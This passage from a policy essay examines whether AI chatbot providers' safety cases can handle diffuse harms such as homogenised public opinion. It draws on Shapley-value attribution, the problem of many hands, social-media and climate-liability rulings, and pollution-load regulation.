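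Leaving each organisation to look after its own part is not a safe alternative. According to *Safety III A Systems Approach to Safety* (2026), many separate efforts to make healthcare safer have reduced harm in limited areas without producing the widespread improvement that reformers wanted. Most concentrated on doctors and nurses, who have little control over how hospitals run. Separate safety cases from AI providers could have the same weakness.

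*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed proposal for a wider case. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The proposal arranges several arguments in layers. The lowest concern the AI model, and those above them concern the system that uses it, such as a vehicle or a medical procedure. At the top is an ethical argument about whether it is right to deploy the system at all. One of the ethical argument's central claims is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are "equitable across all affected stakeholders". Those stakeholders can include people who don't use the system, so a developer could not dismiss a harm just because it falls on them.

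A claim about equity works well for discrimination. The developer has to argue, for example, that no group bears the risks without sharing in the benefits, and that the system will not entrench existing inequalities. Such a claim works less well for homogenisation, because the loss of variety may affect everyone equally, and a country where everyone had come to hold the same opinion could pass a test of equity.

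The ethical argument also has a part about avoiding harm, where a developer could name the loss of variety. But the claim would need support from the arguments below it, which deal with the hazards of particular systems. In one worked example, engineers working on a satellite that detects wildfires start from the danger that the emergency services will miss a fire. They then require the alert service to report fires within three hours, locate them within 200 metres and identify 95% of those that the satellite's instrument captures. In another, an AI system recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. Researchers found that it made sudden large changes in dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians, and they reduced its rate to 8% by changing how they trained it.

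In these examples the engineers know roughly whom the system can hurt, and they can change its design if it falls short. The same is true of the robot that helps people dress, which involves a user, a home and a support team. The one example about a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covers tests of its dangerous capabilities and of whether attackers could get past its safeguards. None of the examples involves a harm that depends on what a competitor's product does.

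To limit homogenisation, an engineer might require a chatbot's answers to a political question to vary by at least a certain amount. The right amount would depend on which other chatbots people use and what those chatbots tell them. Habli and colleagues allow several system arguments to sit under one ethical argument, as when an aviation safety case covers equipment on the ground and in the air. In principle, rival chatbots could each have a system argument under a shared ethical argument, but somebody would have to be responsible for the shared one. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and they call for more case studies.

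Population-level harms do have a system boundary, since an analyst can draw one around an entire country if necessary. But the critics are right that, for some of these harms, nobody controls the smallest system that contains them. This is a serious problem when several providers' models converge. Jiang and colleagues found similar answers across rival companies' models, which suggests that homogenisation would often arise this way. The problem is less serious when one company's model dominates, when the same company runs both the model and the platform, or when the harm stays inside one institution.

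The lack of a controller also makes it harder for a provider to argue that its own product is safe. Leveson expects the designers of a component to meet safety requirements set by the designers of the larger system. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, need not prove that the whole airspace is safe, because others have worked out what each aircraft must do. Nobody has worked out such requirements for chatbots and public opinion. A provider could measure and report how much its chatbot's answers vary, but it couldn't know whether they varied enough.

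## Can a diffuse harm be traced to one provider?

Even if a regulator settled the boundary problem by including every chatbot in a country, each provider would still have to say how much of their combined harm came from its own product. Critics doubt that anyone could work this out, because so many parties contribute and each contribution may be too small to notice.

### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions in different ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

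AI products also involve many parties. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one company supplies training data, a second trains a model, a third adapts it, a fourth puts it into service, and a user then causes harm. Proving each party's share would be difficult. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every company can plausibly blame another. Smuha finds the problem at three levels: the components of a system, the people in the organisation that uses it, and the network of organisations that use the same application. She thinks the cause is virtually impossible to identify at the third level, where there may be no single cause.

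Smuha also names the two obstacles to complaining mentioned earlier. The knowledge-gap problem is that people don't notice a harm or can't prove it, and the threshold problem is that the harm is too small to be worth challenging. The causal link is even harder to establish because societal harm usually appears long after people start using a system.

These obstacles matter more for a lawsuit than for a safety case. The threshold problem largely disappears, because the provider has to make the safety case whether or not anyone has been injured badly enough to sue. The knowledge gap is smaller because the provider has records of its own conversations, but the provider still lacks records of its rivals' conversations and of what its users went on to think.

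### Contributions too small to notice

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case of imperceptible harm called the Harmless Torturers. In the New Statesman's retelling, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain by one step. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but together the presses cause agony. If imperceptible effects don't count morally, none of the torturers has done anything wrong, which is absurd.

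Parfit first offered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. Either the tiny effects are real and add up, or each torturer is guilty as a member of a group that inflicts agony together. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he withdrew the second explanation and argued that the effects of single acts are always enough to explain the wrong. His example is a driver in Los Angeles who fails to repair the purifier on a car exhaust and so makes the air imperceptibly worse for a great many people. Parfit considers this just as bad as imposing the same total harm on one person. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, denies that it is a truism that only the effects of the particular act matter. A small share in a joint harm can count on either view.

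The small effect of each conversation is a weak defence for a chatbot provider. One conversation may change one person's opinion imperceptibly, but there are few large providers, and one with 100 million users holds at least 100 million conversations. Its position is unlike that of one torturer among a thousand, each of whom presses a button once and adds an imperceptible amount of pain.

A better defence is that the harm would have happened anyway. Parfit imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart bound for wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man a little more to drink until the cart is full. After that, another pint only makes it overflow. Similarly, if a country's opinions had already converged as far as they could, one more uniform chatbot would change nothing, and every provider could truthfully say that its own chatbot made no difference.

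Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies to a version of this defence, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone who could have done the same thing, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause of a harm if, in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce the harm, it would not have happened without that act.

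Lawyers have a similar difficulty with two campfires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have been enough. Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the harm would not have occurred without it. This test would clear both campers, because the other fire would have burned the house down anyway. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss an alternative, the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of acts. Each fire forms a sufficient set by itself, so both campers count as causes, but the test does not measure how much each contributed.

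### Dividing a harm of 100

Suppose three providers, A, B and C, expose a population to 5, 3 and 2 units of influence. The harm is the square of the total exposure:

H = (5 + 3 + 2)² = 100

Squaring is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a harm that grows when people meet the same ideas everywhere. Squaring makes the providers' effects interact, so the harm is difficult to divide among them. The table lists three answers to how much harm each provider causes.

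| Provider | Exposure | Harm if it acts alone | Fall in harm if it is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 51 | 30 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 36 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 38 | 162 | 100 |

The fourth column shows the results of the but-for test. Without A, the exposure is 5 and the harm is 25, so A accounts for 75. The three but-for amounts add up to 162, which is more than the actual harm of 100. If each provider's harm is instead calculated as if it acted alone, the amounts add up to 38.

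The discrepancy comes from the extra harm that providers cause in combination. A and B together cause 64, which is 30 more than the 25 and 9 they cause separately. The extra harm is 20 for A and C and 12 for B and C, which brings the total for the three pairs to 62. Adding up the stand-alone harms leaves out this 62, while adding up the but-for amounts counts it twice, because removing either provider in a pair removes all of that pair's extra harm.

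The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both errors. An analyst imagines the providers joining the market one at a time and records how much harm each adds on arrival. A adds 25 if it comes first, 55 if it follows B, 45 if it follows C, and 75 if it comes last. A comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, so its average is:

(25 + 25 + 55 + 45 + 75 + 75) / 6 = 50

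This amounts to splitting the extra harm between each pair equally.

In this example the Shapley values are also proportional to exposure, so a regulator could skip the calculation and charge each provider 10 per unit. This proportionality results from squaring the total and doesn't hold in general. Ferey and Dehez describe three firms that pour 50, 30 and 30 units of chemicals into a pond where the salmon die if the total exceeds 75. Shares in proportion to volume would be 45%, 27% and 27%, but the Shapley shares are two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth, because the first firm is needed in every combination that kills the fish. The but-for test would make the first firm liable for everything, although it couldn't have killed the fish alone.

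### When users move to a rival

All these figures assume that a provider's users stop using chatbots when it withdraws, but they might switch to a rival instead. If A withdraws and all its users go to B and C, which influence them just as much as A did, the total exposure stays at 10 and the harm at 100. A's but-for contribution is then zero, and by the same reasoning so are B's and C's. This is Thompson's excuse in a commercial setting, and it is more plausible here because rival models give similar answers.

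In practice, only some users would switch. If 80% of A's users moved, the total exposure would fall to 9 and the harm to 81, leaving A with a but-for contribution of 19. The contribution could be anything from 0 to 75, depending on what people would do if their usual chatbot disappeared. A provider has little evidence about this unless it suffers a long outage or a ban.

The Shapley value still requires an analyst to choose the counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened had a service been absent or different. If everyone would always move to whichever providers remained, any one provider alone would cause the full 100. Whoever joined first would add all the harm and the others would add none, so each provider would get a third, even though A has two and a half times C's exposure. The shares always add up to the whole harm, whichever counterfactuals the analyst chooses. There are seven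 possible combinations with three providers and 1,023 with ten, but people can observe only the one that exists.

### Blame, liability and change

None of the columns in the table measures blame. For Thompson, a person is to blame only if their action helped to cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, and an executive can be to blame for a mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely. If the same conditions apply to companies, a provider that had tested for homogenisation and hidden the results would deserve more blame than a larger rival that had no reason to suspect it. Parfit adds that blame isn't a fixed quantity to share out. Two people who murder someone together don't each deserve half a murderer's blame, so a total above 100% is no objection.

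In contrast, compensation should normally add up to the damage. For a harm of 100, charging the but-for amounts would collect 162, and charging the stand-alone amounts would collect 38. Ferey and Dehez favour the Shapley value because it distributes the whole damage and no more, assigns nothing to anyone who made no difference in any combination, and gives equal contributors equal shares. It also gives the same result whether a court handles two separate harms together or one at a time. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), they show that a weighted version matches the two steps recommended in an influential American summary of tort law, which are to divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

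A rule that divides a bill fairly can still give companies too little reason to improve. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers*, compare liability rules by the incentives they create. In the three-provider example, if A cuts its exposure from 5 to 4, the harm falls by 19, from 100 to 81. Under Shapley liability, A's bill drops from 50 to 36, so A saves only 14, while B and C save the other 5. Under but-for liability, A's bill drops from 75 to 56, so it saves the full 19. The but-for rule overcharges the group but gives each provider the right incentive, at least while users stay with their current providers.

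To decide what to change, a provider needs to know how much a change would reduce the harm, not its own share of the total. These figures can differ widely. For example, the average harm per unit of exposure may be 10, while removing one unit prevents 19. Parfit makes the same point about joint harms in general. He accepts the idea that each person produces a share of the total only when the average effect equals the marginal effect, which is the effect of one more act.

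### Existing and choosing a design

A provider's presence in the market and its design choices can have very different effects. Suppose A stays in the market but redesigns its chatbot so that each conversation has half as much influence. If its users stay, the total exposure falls to 7.5 and the harm to about 56, a reduction of 44. If a fifth of them dislike the new version and move to rivals, the harm falls to 64. The redesign achieves nothing only if all of them leave. A could therefore be right that closing down would be pointless and still be able to prevent more than a third of the harm by redesigning its chatbot.

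A design effect can also be easier to predict than a provider's share. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two providers that each serve half the population, the first stops influencing its users and they spread evenly over ten views. Then 55% of the country will hold whichever view the second provider promotes, and 5% will hold each of the others. The effective number of views rises to about 5.3, from 1 if the two providers had been promoting the same view or from 2 if they had been promoting opposite ones. The first provider can therefore predict an improvement without knowing which view its competitor promotes, although the size of the improvement depends on that view.

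Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a formal measure of what a firm can change. They define a digital platform's performative power as:

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of people who interact with the firm, z(u) describes person u currently, and z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm takes action f, such as changing its ranking algorithm. The formula averages how much an action would change each person, then takes the largest average that any available action could produce. An investigator can therefore get a lower bound on the firm's power by testing a single action, without modeling the market or knowing the firm's aims. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, adds that the measure can quantify the effect of an action the firm has already taken.

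Performative power measures how far people move, not whether they move closer together, so it would need adapting to measure homogenisation. An analyst could, for example, treat towns as the participants and measure the variety of opinion in each. A more serious limitation is that competition can reduce performative power to zero. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because neither can make people adapt to it when they could switch to the other. A provider might likewise argue that users would leave if it made an unpopular redesign. That argument is less convincing for changes that users barely notice, and a person is unlikely to leave a chatbot because it starts giving other people more varied answers.

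### What courts have needed to know

American courts have recently had to decide whether one company was responsible for a widespread harm with many possible causes. In August 2026 a judge found that New Mexico had a youth mental health crisis (First Judicial District Court, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, he called Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, "a significant contributing cause" and ordered the company to pay $567 million towards remedies. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution, as Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

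The judge focused on design. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations among the features he criticised. MLex's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not seek "to close or demolish" the platforms. He instead ordered changes including warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). For an order of this kind, it matters much more whether the features keep teenagers online than whether they would have spent the same hours on TikTok if Instagram had never existed.

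Other cases have also gone ahead even though several parties contributed to the harm. A Los Angeles jury held both Meta and Google liable for harming the same young woman, and the trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press (2026). Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states, and several attorneys general described the deal as addressing its part in an "industrywide problem". A settlement doesn't establish causation, though, and a court would have more trouble with a fall in the variety of opinion, because that injures no particular person.

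### How much attribution a safety case needs

The critics are right about claims that a service causes less than a stated amount of harm, because the provider has to attribute part of the total to itself. In the example, A could report 0, 25, 50 or 75, depending on the attribution rule and on what its users would do without it. A limit of 30 would be almost meaningless unless a regulator had fixed the rule and the assumption about users in advance, since A could choose a method that kept it under the limit.

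A provider can make a narrower claim, that no practicable change to its design would reduce the harm by more than a stated amount. Thompson recommends a similar approach when nobody seems responsible for a disaster. It may be impossible to name who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but it is much easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. The narrower claim also suits the middle region of British risk regulation, where an operator has to justify not reducing a risk further. The operator can do this by comparing its design with the alternatives, without knowing its share of the national total.

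This claim's weak point is the choice of alternatives. A provider could make almost any chatbot look good by comparing it with a worse one, or by leaving out changes that would drive users away, so someone else should help choose the comparison. Thompson suggests appointing overseers in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and recommend changes, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect this task. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but he admits that these requirements conflict because much of the knowledge comes from insiders.

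The estimate would also go out of date as the market changed. Cutting A's exposure by one unit prevents 19 units of harm when its rivals' exposure totals 5, but 29 if their exposure doubles. The scope of the safety case would have to state what the provider assumed about the rest of the market, and the case should expire when those assumptions no longer hold. This is still much less demanding than dividing the whole harm, and for most decisions within a provider's control, a safety case needs to attribute only the narrower effect.

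Showing that the total harm is tolerable isn't enough. Suppose A, B and C each find that they can practicably cut one unit of exposure, and do so. Each could correctly report that its own cut, made alone, would prevent 19 units of harm, and those figures add up to 57. Together the cuts prevent 51, because their benefits overlap, and 49 units of harm remain. All three providers would have done everything practicable without having to argue that 49 was acceptable.

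## Does climate attribution show how to divide the harm?

Fossil fuel companies share responsibility for a heatwave much as chatbot providers would share responsibility for a narrowing of opinion. Many companies contribute, their emissions mix in the air, and none could have caused the heatwave alone. Climate scientists can still estimate how much one company's products contributed, and plaintiffs have begun to cite such estimates in lawsuits. If the method worked for AI, a provider could state its share of a population-level harm, with a margin of error.

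### How researchers attribute a heatwave

Nobody can rerun a summer without greenhouse gases, so researchers compare two chances. P₁ is the chance of a heatwave in the actual climate, and P₀ is its chance in a modelled climate without human emissions. The fraction of attributable risk is:

FAR = 1 − P₀/P₁

Suppose emissions have raised the yearly chance of a certain heatwave from 1% to 4%. The fraction of the risk attributable to emissions is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Over a century, we would expect four such heatwaves with the emissions and one without, so emissions account for three of the four, but nobody can identify which three.

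*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) describes how lawyers could use this figure. Under the original 2003 proposal, those who contributed to the warming would pay for the attributable fraction of the damage in proportion to their contributions. In the example, a company responsible for 2% of the warming would owe 2% of 75%, or 1.5%, of the damage.

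In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) made the comparison for 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023. They took each heatwave's dates and region from a disaster database and calculated the average temperature in that region over those dates. Then they used weather records and climate models to estimate how the chance of such a temperature depends on the average global temperature, and calculated the chance at the actual global temperature and at its 1850–1900 level. They repeated the calculation many times on resampled data to see how much the results varied.

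For the American part of the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, they found that climate change had added 3.1°C, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.1°C. Their central estimate was that climate change had made the heatwave more than 10,000 times as likely, with a lower bound of seven times. The fraction of attributable risk varies far less, from 0.86 at a ratio of seven to 0.9999 at a ratio of 10,000.

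The fraction is less useful for calculating damage. Callahan and Mankin point out that losses often depend on how hot it gets, not just on how often the temperature passes some level. Multiplying the damage by the fraction can therefore give the wrong amount.

### From one company to a heatwave

Quilcaille and colleagues estimated the warming caused by each of 180 "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. These include companies such as ExxonMobil and states such as the former Soviet Union. For each producer, they ran a simplified climate model with all emissions, and then again without the carbon dioxide and methane from that producer's products. Together, the 180 account for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023.

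A producer's share in these figures includes the emissions from fuel its customers burn. Quilcaille and colleagues note that researchers could assign the same emissions to countries or individuals instead, so a company's share depends on an accounting convention chosen before any modelling.

The chance of a heatwave doesn't rise in a straight line with temperature, which creates the same difficulty as in the earlier example of three providers and a harm of 100. A company's contribution depends on whether it is removed from today's climate or added to a climate without the other carbon majors. Quilcaille and colleagues average the two results. The same method would give provider A 50, the average of 75 and 25, and would give B 30 and C 20. These are the Shapley values, but only because the extra harm in that example comes from pairs of providers. In the case of the three firms and the poisoned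 pond, averaging would assign half of the harm to the largest firm and the rest to no one. Quilcaille and colleagues therefore checked whether the contributions they calculated added up to the total chance of each heatwave. They dropped the only heatwave that failed this check, which was in Cyprus.

Emissions from Elgaugol, a Russian coal producer and the smallest carbon major, were enough to make 16 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the preindustrial climate. Saudi Aramco's emissions were enough to do the same for 51 heatwaves, according to Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms*, but they made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average.

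Such large multiples are possible because the starting chance is tiny. Suppose emissions have raised the yearly chance of a heatwave from one in a billion to 1%, and one company accounts for a thousandth of the increase. That company has added 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance, which is 10,000 times the original chance. But without the company, the yearly chance would still be 0.999%. The multiple is correct, but badly misleading as a measure of the company's share of responsibility. Scientific American reports that many of the company-level estimates are also very uncertain, because the most extreme heatwaves are rare.

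### From a heatwave to a sum of money

Callahan and Mankin extend the chain to economic damage. They first run a simple climate model 1,001 times with and without a company's emissions, varying the model's settings within accepted limits. By their estimate, Chevron's products caused about 0.025°C of the warming in 2020. Next, they use 80 simulations from more detailed models to estimate how global warming changes the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region. Lastly, they apply a damage function, a statistical relationship between the temperature of those days and economic growth, estimated from regional data for 1979–2016. Tropical regions lose more than a percentage point of growth for each extra degree on the hottest days, while temperate regions lose little.

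The range for the final figure comes from 10,000 random draws from the uncertainty in every step. Extreme heat from the emissions of 111 companies cost the world an estimated $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The uncertainty can be larger, relative to the estimate, for a single heatwave. Chevron's emissions cost Russia an estimated $2.8 billion in the 2010 heatwave, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

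The total is fairly easy to divide. Removing investor-owned companies as a group lowers the losses by about $14 trillion, and removing state-owned companies lowers them by another $14 trillion, so the two amounts add up to the total. In the three-provider example, by contrast, the but-for amounts added up to 162 for a harm of 100. The climate amounts add up because losses in this model rise almost in proportion to emissions, with each extra percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adding about $834 billion.

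The shares still depend on choices that modeling can't settle, such as the year from which to count emissions. An emitter with 5% of the world's emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion in losses if the count begins in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it begins in 1977, when ExxonMobil first successfully projected global warming, and $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of year to lawyers, judges and juries. They exclude the benefits of fossil fuels, arguing that the companies have already been paid for them.

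The estimate that Chevron's emissions caused $1.98 trillion of damage holds the oil market constant, so it doesn't account for substitution. If Chevron had never drilled, its rivals would probably have sold more oil, and its absence would have prevented less damage than that. But the calculation also fits a world in which Chevron sold the same fuel and somehow removed the carbon, which is more like an AI provider redesigning its chatbot than leaving the market.

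The step from heat to money is the most open to dispute. In December 2025, three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research retracted a prominent Nature paper on the economic damage from climate change, after two published critiques. The journal considered the necessary changes too large for a correction, according to the institute's statement, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The researchers told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the critics and had corrected their economic data and method. A network of central banks and financial supervisors had just updated its climate scenarios based on the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

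The retraction shows how fragile an estimate can be when it depends on how economies respond. The physical part of the chain is much more reliable. Callahan and Mankin's climate model gives 1.05°C of human-caused warming for 2010–2019, close to the official best estimate of 1.07°C. The retraction doesn't overturn their figures, because they took their damage function from their own earlier research. Nor does it show that the damage is small. The Potsdam researchers' revised analysis, which they planned to resubmit, still finds substantial losses that exceed the cost of cutting emissions.

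### What courts have done with the shares

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He feared that a melting glacier would make the lake above the city overflow and flood his house. RWE had produced about 0.38% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, so he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, roughly €17,000.

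A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. It found no "linear causal chain" from RWE to the lake, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG*. The judges also thought that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions and that nobody could attribute harm to one emitter once all the gases had mixed, according to the law firm Ashurst. The critics make nearly the same objections to tracing AI's harms.

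The appeal court in Hamm rejected these arguments in May 2025. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains the reasoning. The court held that RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the alleged harm as it stood, despite the other causes, because the risk would have been slightly lower without them. It also refused to dismiss RWE's 0.38% share as too small, because RWE was large compared with other emitters, which the court considered the relevant comparison rather than the world total. It found that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, because a company of its size has a duty to keep up with the science. The court did not expect a flood of lawsuits against ordinary people, because their emissions are too small to create liability.

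By this reasoning, a large AI provider could not excuse itself by pointing out that schools, newspapers and friends also influence opinion. It would be compared with other single influences, few of which reach 100 million people.

Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1% and expected the water to be only a few centimetres deep. Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) criticises the experts for ignoring rockfalls and for projecting past events into a warming future without adjustment. It also notes that the ruling is final but doesn't bind other German courts. Dividing responsibility took a single multiplication, but the claim failed because the danger was too small. A claim about homogenisation would probably meet the same obstacle first, since nobody has shown that a country's opinions have narrowed.

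But the court's threshold would be a poor guide for a safety case. A 1% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 3,000 a year. That may be too small to justify a claim over one house, but it is far above the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues suggest for an event that kills 1,000 people.

Courts elsewhere have mostly argued about who may decide such cases. *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that by May 2025 only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded and none had led to liability damages. New York instead passed a law that would have charged fossil fuel producers $75 billion. *New York's plan to charge fossil-fuel producers $75B for climate change damages* (Levy, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck it down in August 2026. The judge ruled that the state was seeking damages for the combined effect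 of conduct almost everywhere on Earth, which was a matter for federal law.

In October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard an appeal by oil companies that local governments in Colorado had sued. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reports that the justices appeared divided. Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* reports that they worried about almost limitless litigation but struggled to distinguish the case from those over tobacco and opioids. The case concerned whether state courts could hear such claims, not how to calculate a company's share of the harm.

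An Australian ruling from the same week may be more useful to AI regulators, because it did not require dividing the harm into shares. *Two High Courts Grapple With Climate Accountability* (Merner, 2026) describes the case, in which Merner's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, intervened. A planning commission had approved the expansion of a coal mine without considering how to minimise the emissions from burning the coal abroad, which made up 98% of the project's total. The High Court held, by three votes to two, that the commission had to consider conditions to minimise all emissions "to the greatest extent practicable". This test resembles the narrower claim that no practicable change to a chatbot's design would reduce the harm by much more. The mine's owner would have to discuss what it could change, but nobody would have to calculate how much the mine contributed to a future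 heatwave.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Emissions can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne has the same effect whether it comes from Chevron's oil or Gazprom's gas, and researchers can estimate the tonnes from production records. Exposure to AI has no such unit, although the earlier three-provider example assumed one. Counting conversations would treat a request for a recipe like a request for advice on how to vote, and counting minutes or words would be little better. The outcome is easier to measure than the exposure, since the effective number of views in a population could be used the way climate science uses temperature.

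Mixing, which the Essen court saw as an obstacle, is actually what makes climate shares workable. Because the gases spread through one atmosphere, researchers don't need to know whose carbon reached Peru. Exposure to AI doesn't mix in this way. Some people never use a chatbot, while others consult the same one every day. The influence also has a direction, so two providers can reinforce each other or pull a country apart. Greenhouse gases only add warmth. (Burning fossil fuels also releases particles that cool the planet, offsetting about a tenth of the sector's warming. Quilcaille and colleagues left these out because their effects are local and hard to assign to companies.)

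Climate researchers can also rely on physics that others have tested against a long record of temperatures. For AI, there is no tested model for using the short experiments on biased assistants to forecast effects on a whole country over several years, or for connecting AI use to the decline of an institution. Human behaviour would affect every step after the chatbot's answer, whereas in the climate chain it enters mainly at the end, where the Potsdam paper went wrong.

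Even the counterfactual is harder to define for AI. Researchers can simulate the atmosphere without a company's carbon, but a person who doesn't get an answer from one chatbot still has the question and may ask a rival chatbot instead.

### What could carry over

AI providers could state their counterfactuals as climate researchers do. A provider that reports how its chatbot affects the variety of opinion should say whether it compared the chatbot with no chatbot, a rival's chatbot, or a version of its own that gives more varied answers. The last comparison is like assuming that a fuel company still sold its fuel but removed the carbon. It assumes that users stay with the same provider, and the provider can test it.

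Researchers could also use several models of how opinions spread instead of one. Quilcaille and colleagues combined two sets of weather records with up to ten climate models for each heatwave, and discarded any model that failed to match the observed pattern of extremes. Opinion models would need the same screening, because agreement among models that nobody has tested against real changes in opinion may only mean that their designers made the same assumptions.

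Finally, a provider could state its confidence at each link. At present, it would be far more confident about its chatbot's answers than about any lasting effect on opinion. The uncertainties would compound along the chain. If there are three links, each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of nearly seven either way. The top of the range is then about 45 times the bottom, compared with four to five times for Chevron's share of heat damage. With a 45-fold range, a provider could meet a limit on its central estimate and still be causing several times the permitted harm.

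## Could each provider be given a share of a tolerable total?

Climate attribution divides a harm after it has happened. Environmental regulators sometimes decide beforehand how much pollution a river or a human body can tolerate, then divide that amount among the sources. If somebody did this for AI, a provider's safety case would only have to show that its own service stayed within its share, rather than prove that a country's opinions were varied enough.

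### Starting from the river

Cumulative effects assessment judges a project's effects together with those of everything else. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, defined the idea in 1978 in its rules for the environmental reviews that US agencies carry out before approving projects. The definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), requires an agency to add a project's impact to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. The total can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

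The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook for agencies, lists 11 steps. In condensed form, the analyst has to:

1. choose what to protect, such as a trout fishery
2. set the area and the period to study
3. identify the other actions that affect the same fishery
4. fix a baseline and find out how much stress the fishery can take
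5. add up the stresses and compare the total with that threshold
6. change the project if the total is too high, and monitor the results.

Duinker and Greig's *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006) gives an example of why the effects of separate projects need to be added up. Suppose the fish in a stream are unharmed as long as 30% of the water remains. One project takes 40% of the flow and another takes 35%. Either would be harmless alone, but together they leave only 25% of the water, which devastates the fish.

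This method partly answers the boundary objection, because it draws the boundary around what people value rather than the product. The handbook recommends widening the analysis until the effects are no longer significant or no longer interest the people affected. For homogenisation, the analyst would start from the variety of a country's opinions and treat each chatbot, newspaper and school as an influence on it. But such an assessment can only show that the total is too high, so somebody still has to decide who should cut back.

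### Loads and cups

US water law has a formula for this. States list the waters that are too polluted to meet their quality standards, and for each pollutant they calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL), which is the most that the water can receive and still meet the standard. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the formula as:

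TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

ΣWLA is the sum of the shares for point sources, such as sewage works, which need permits to discharge. ΣLA is the sum of the shares for diffuse sources, such as runoff from fields, and for natural background pollution. MOS is a margin of safety, in case the cuts work less well than expected. The state estimates how much of the pollutant the water can absorb and how much is arriving, then divides the permitted amount among the sources. The EPA approves the result or writes a replacement, and the permits must be consistent with the final version. The figures for diffuse sources can be crude, because the federal definition, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Definitions*, allows anything from reasonably accurate estimates to "gross allotments".

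The EPA regulates pesticides using a "risk cup", its picture of how much risk a person may bear. Since 1996 the agency has had to count every route by which a pesticide reaches people, including food, drinking water and use around the home. NASD's *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup*, a fact sheet from an agricultural safety database, explains that if the cup is too full, the agency must lower the residues it allows on food.

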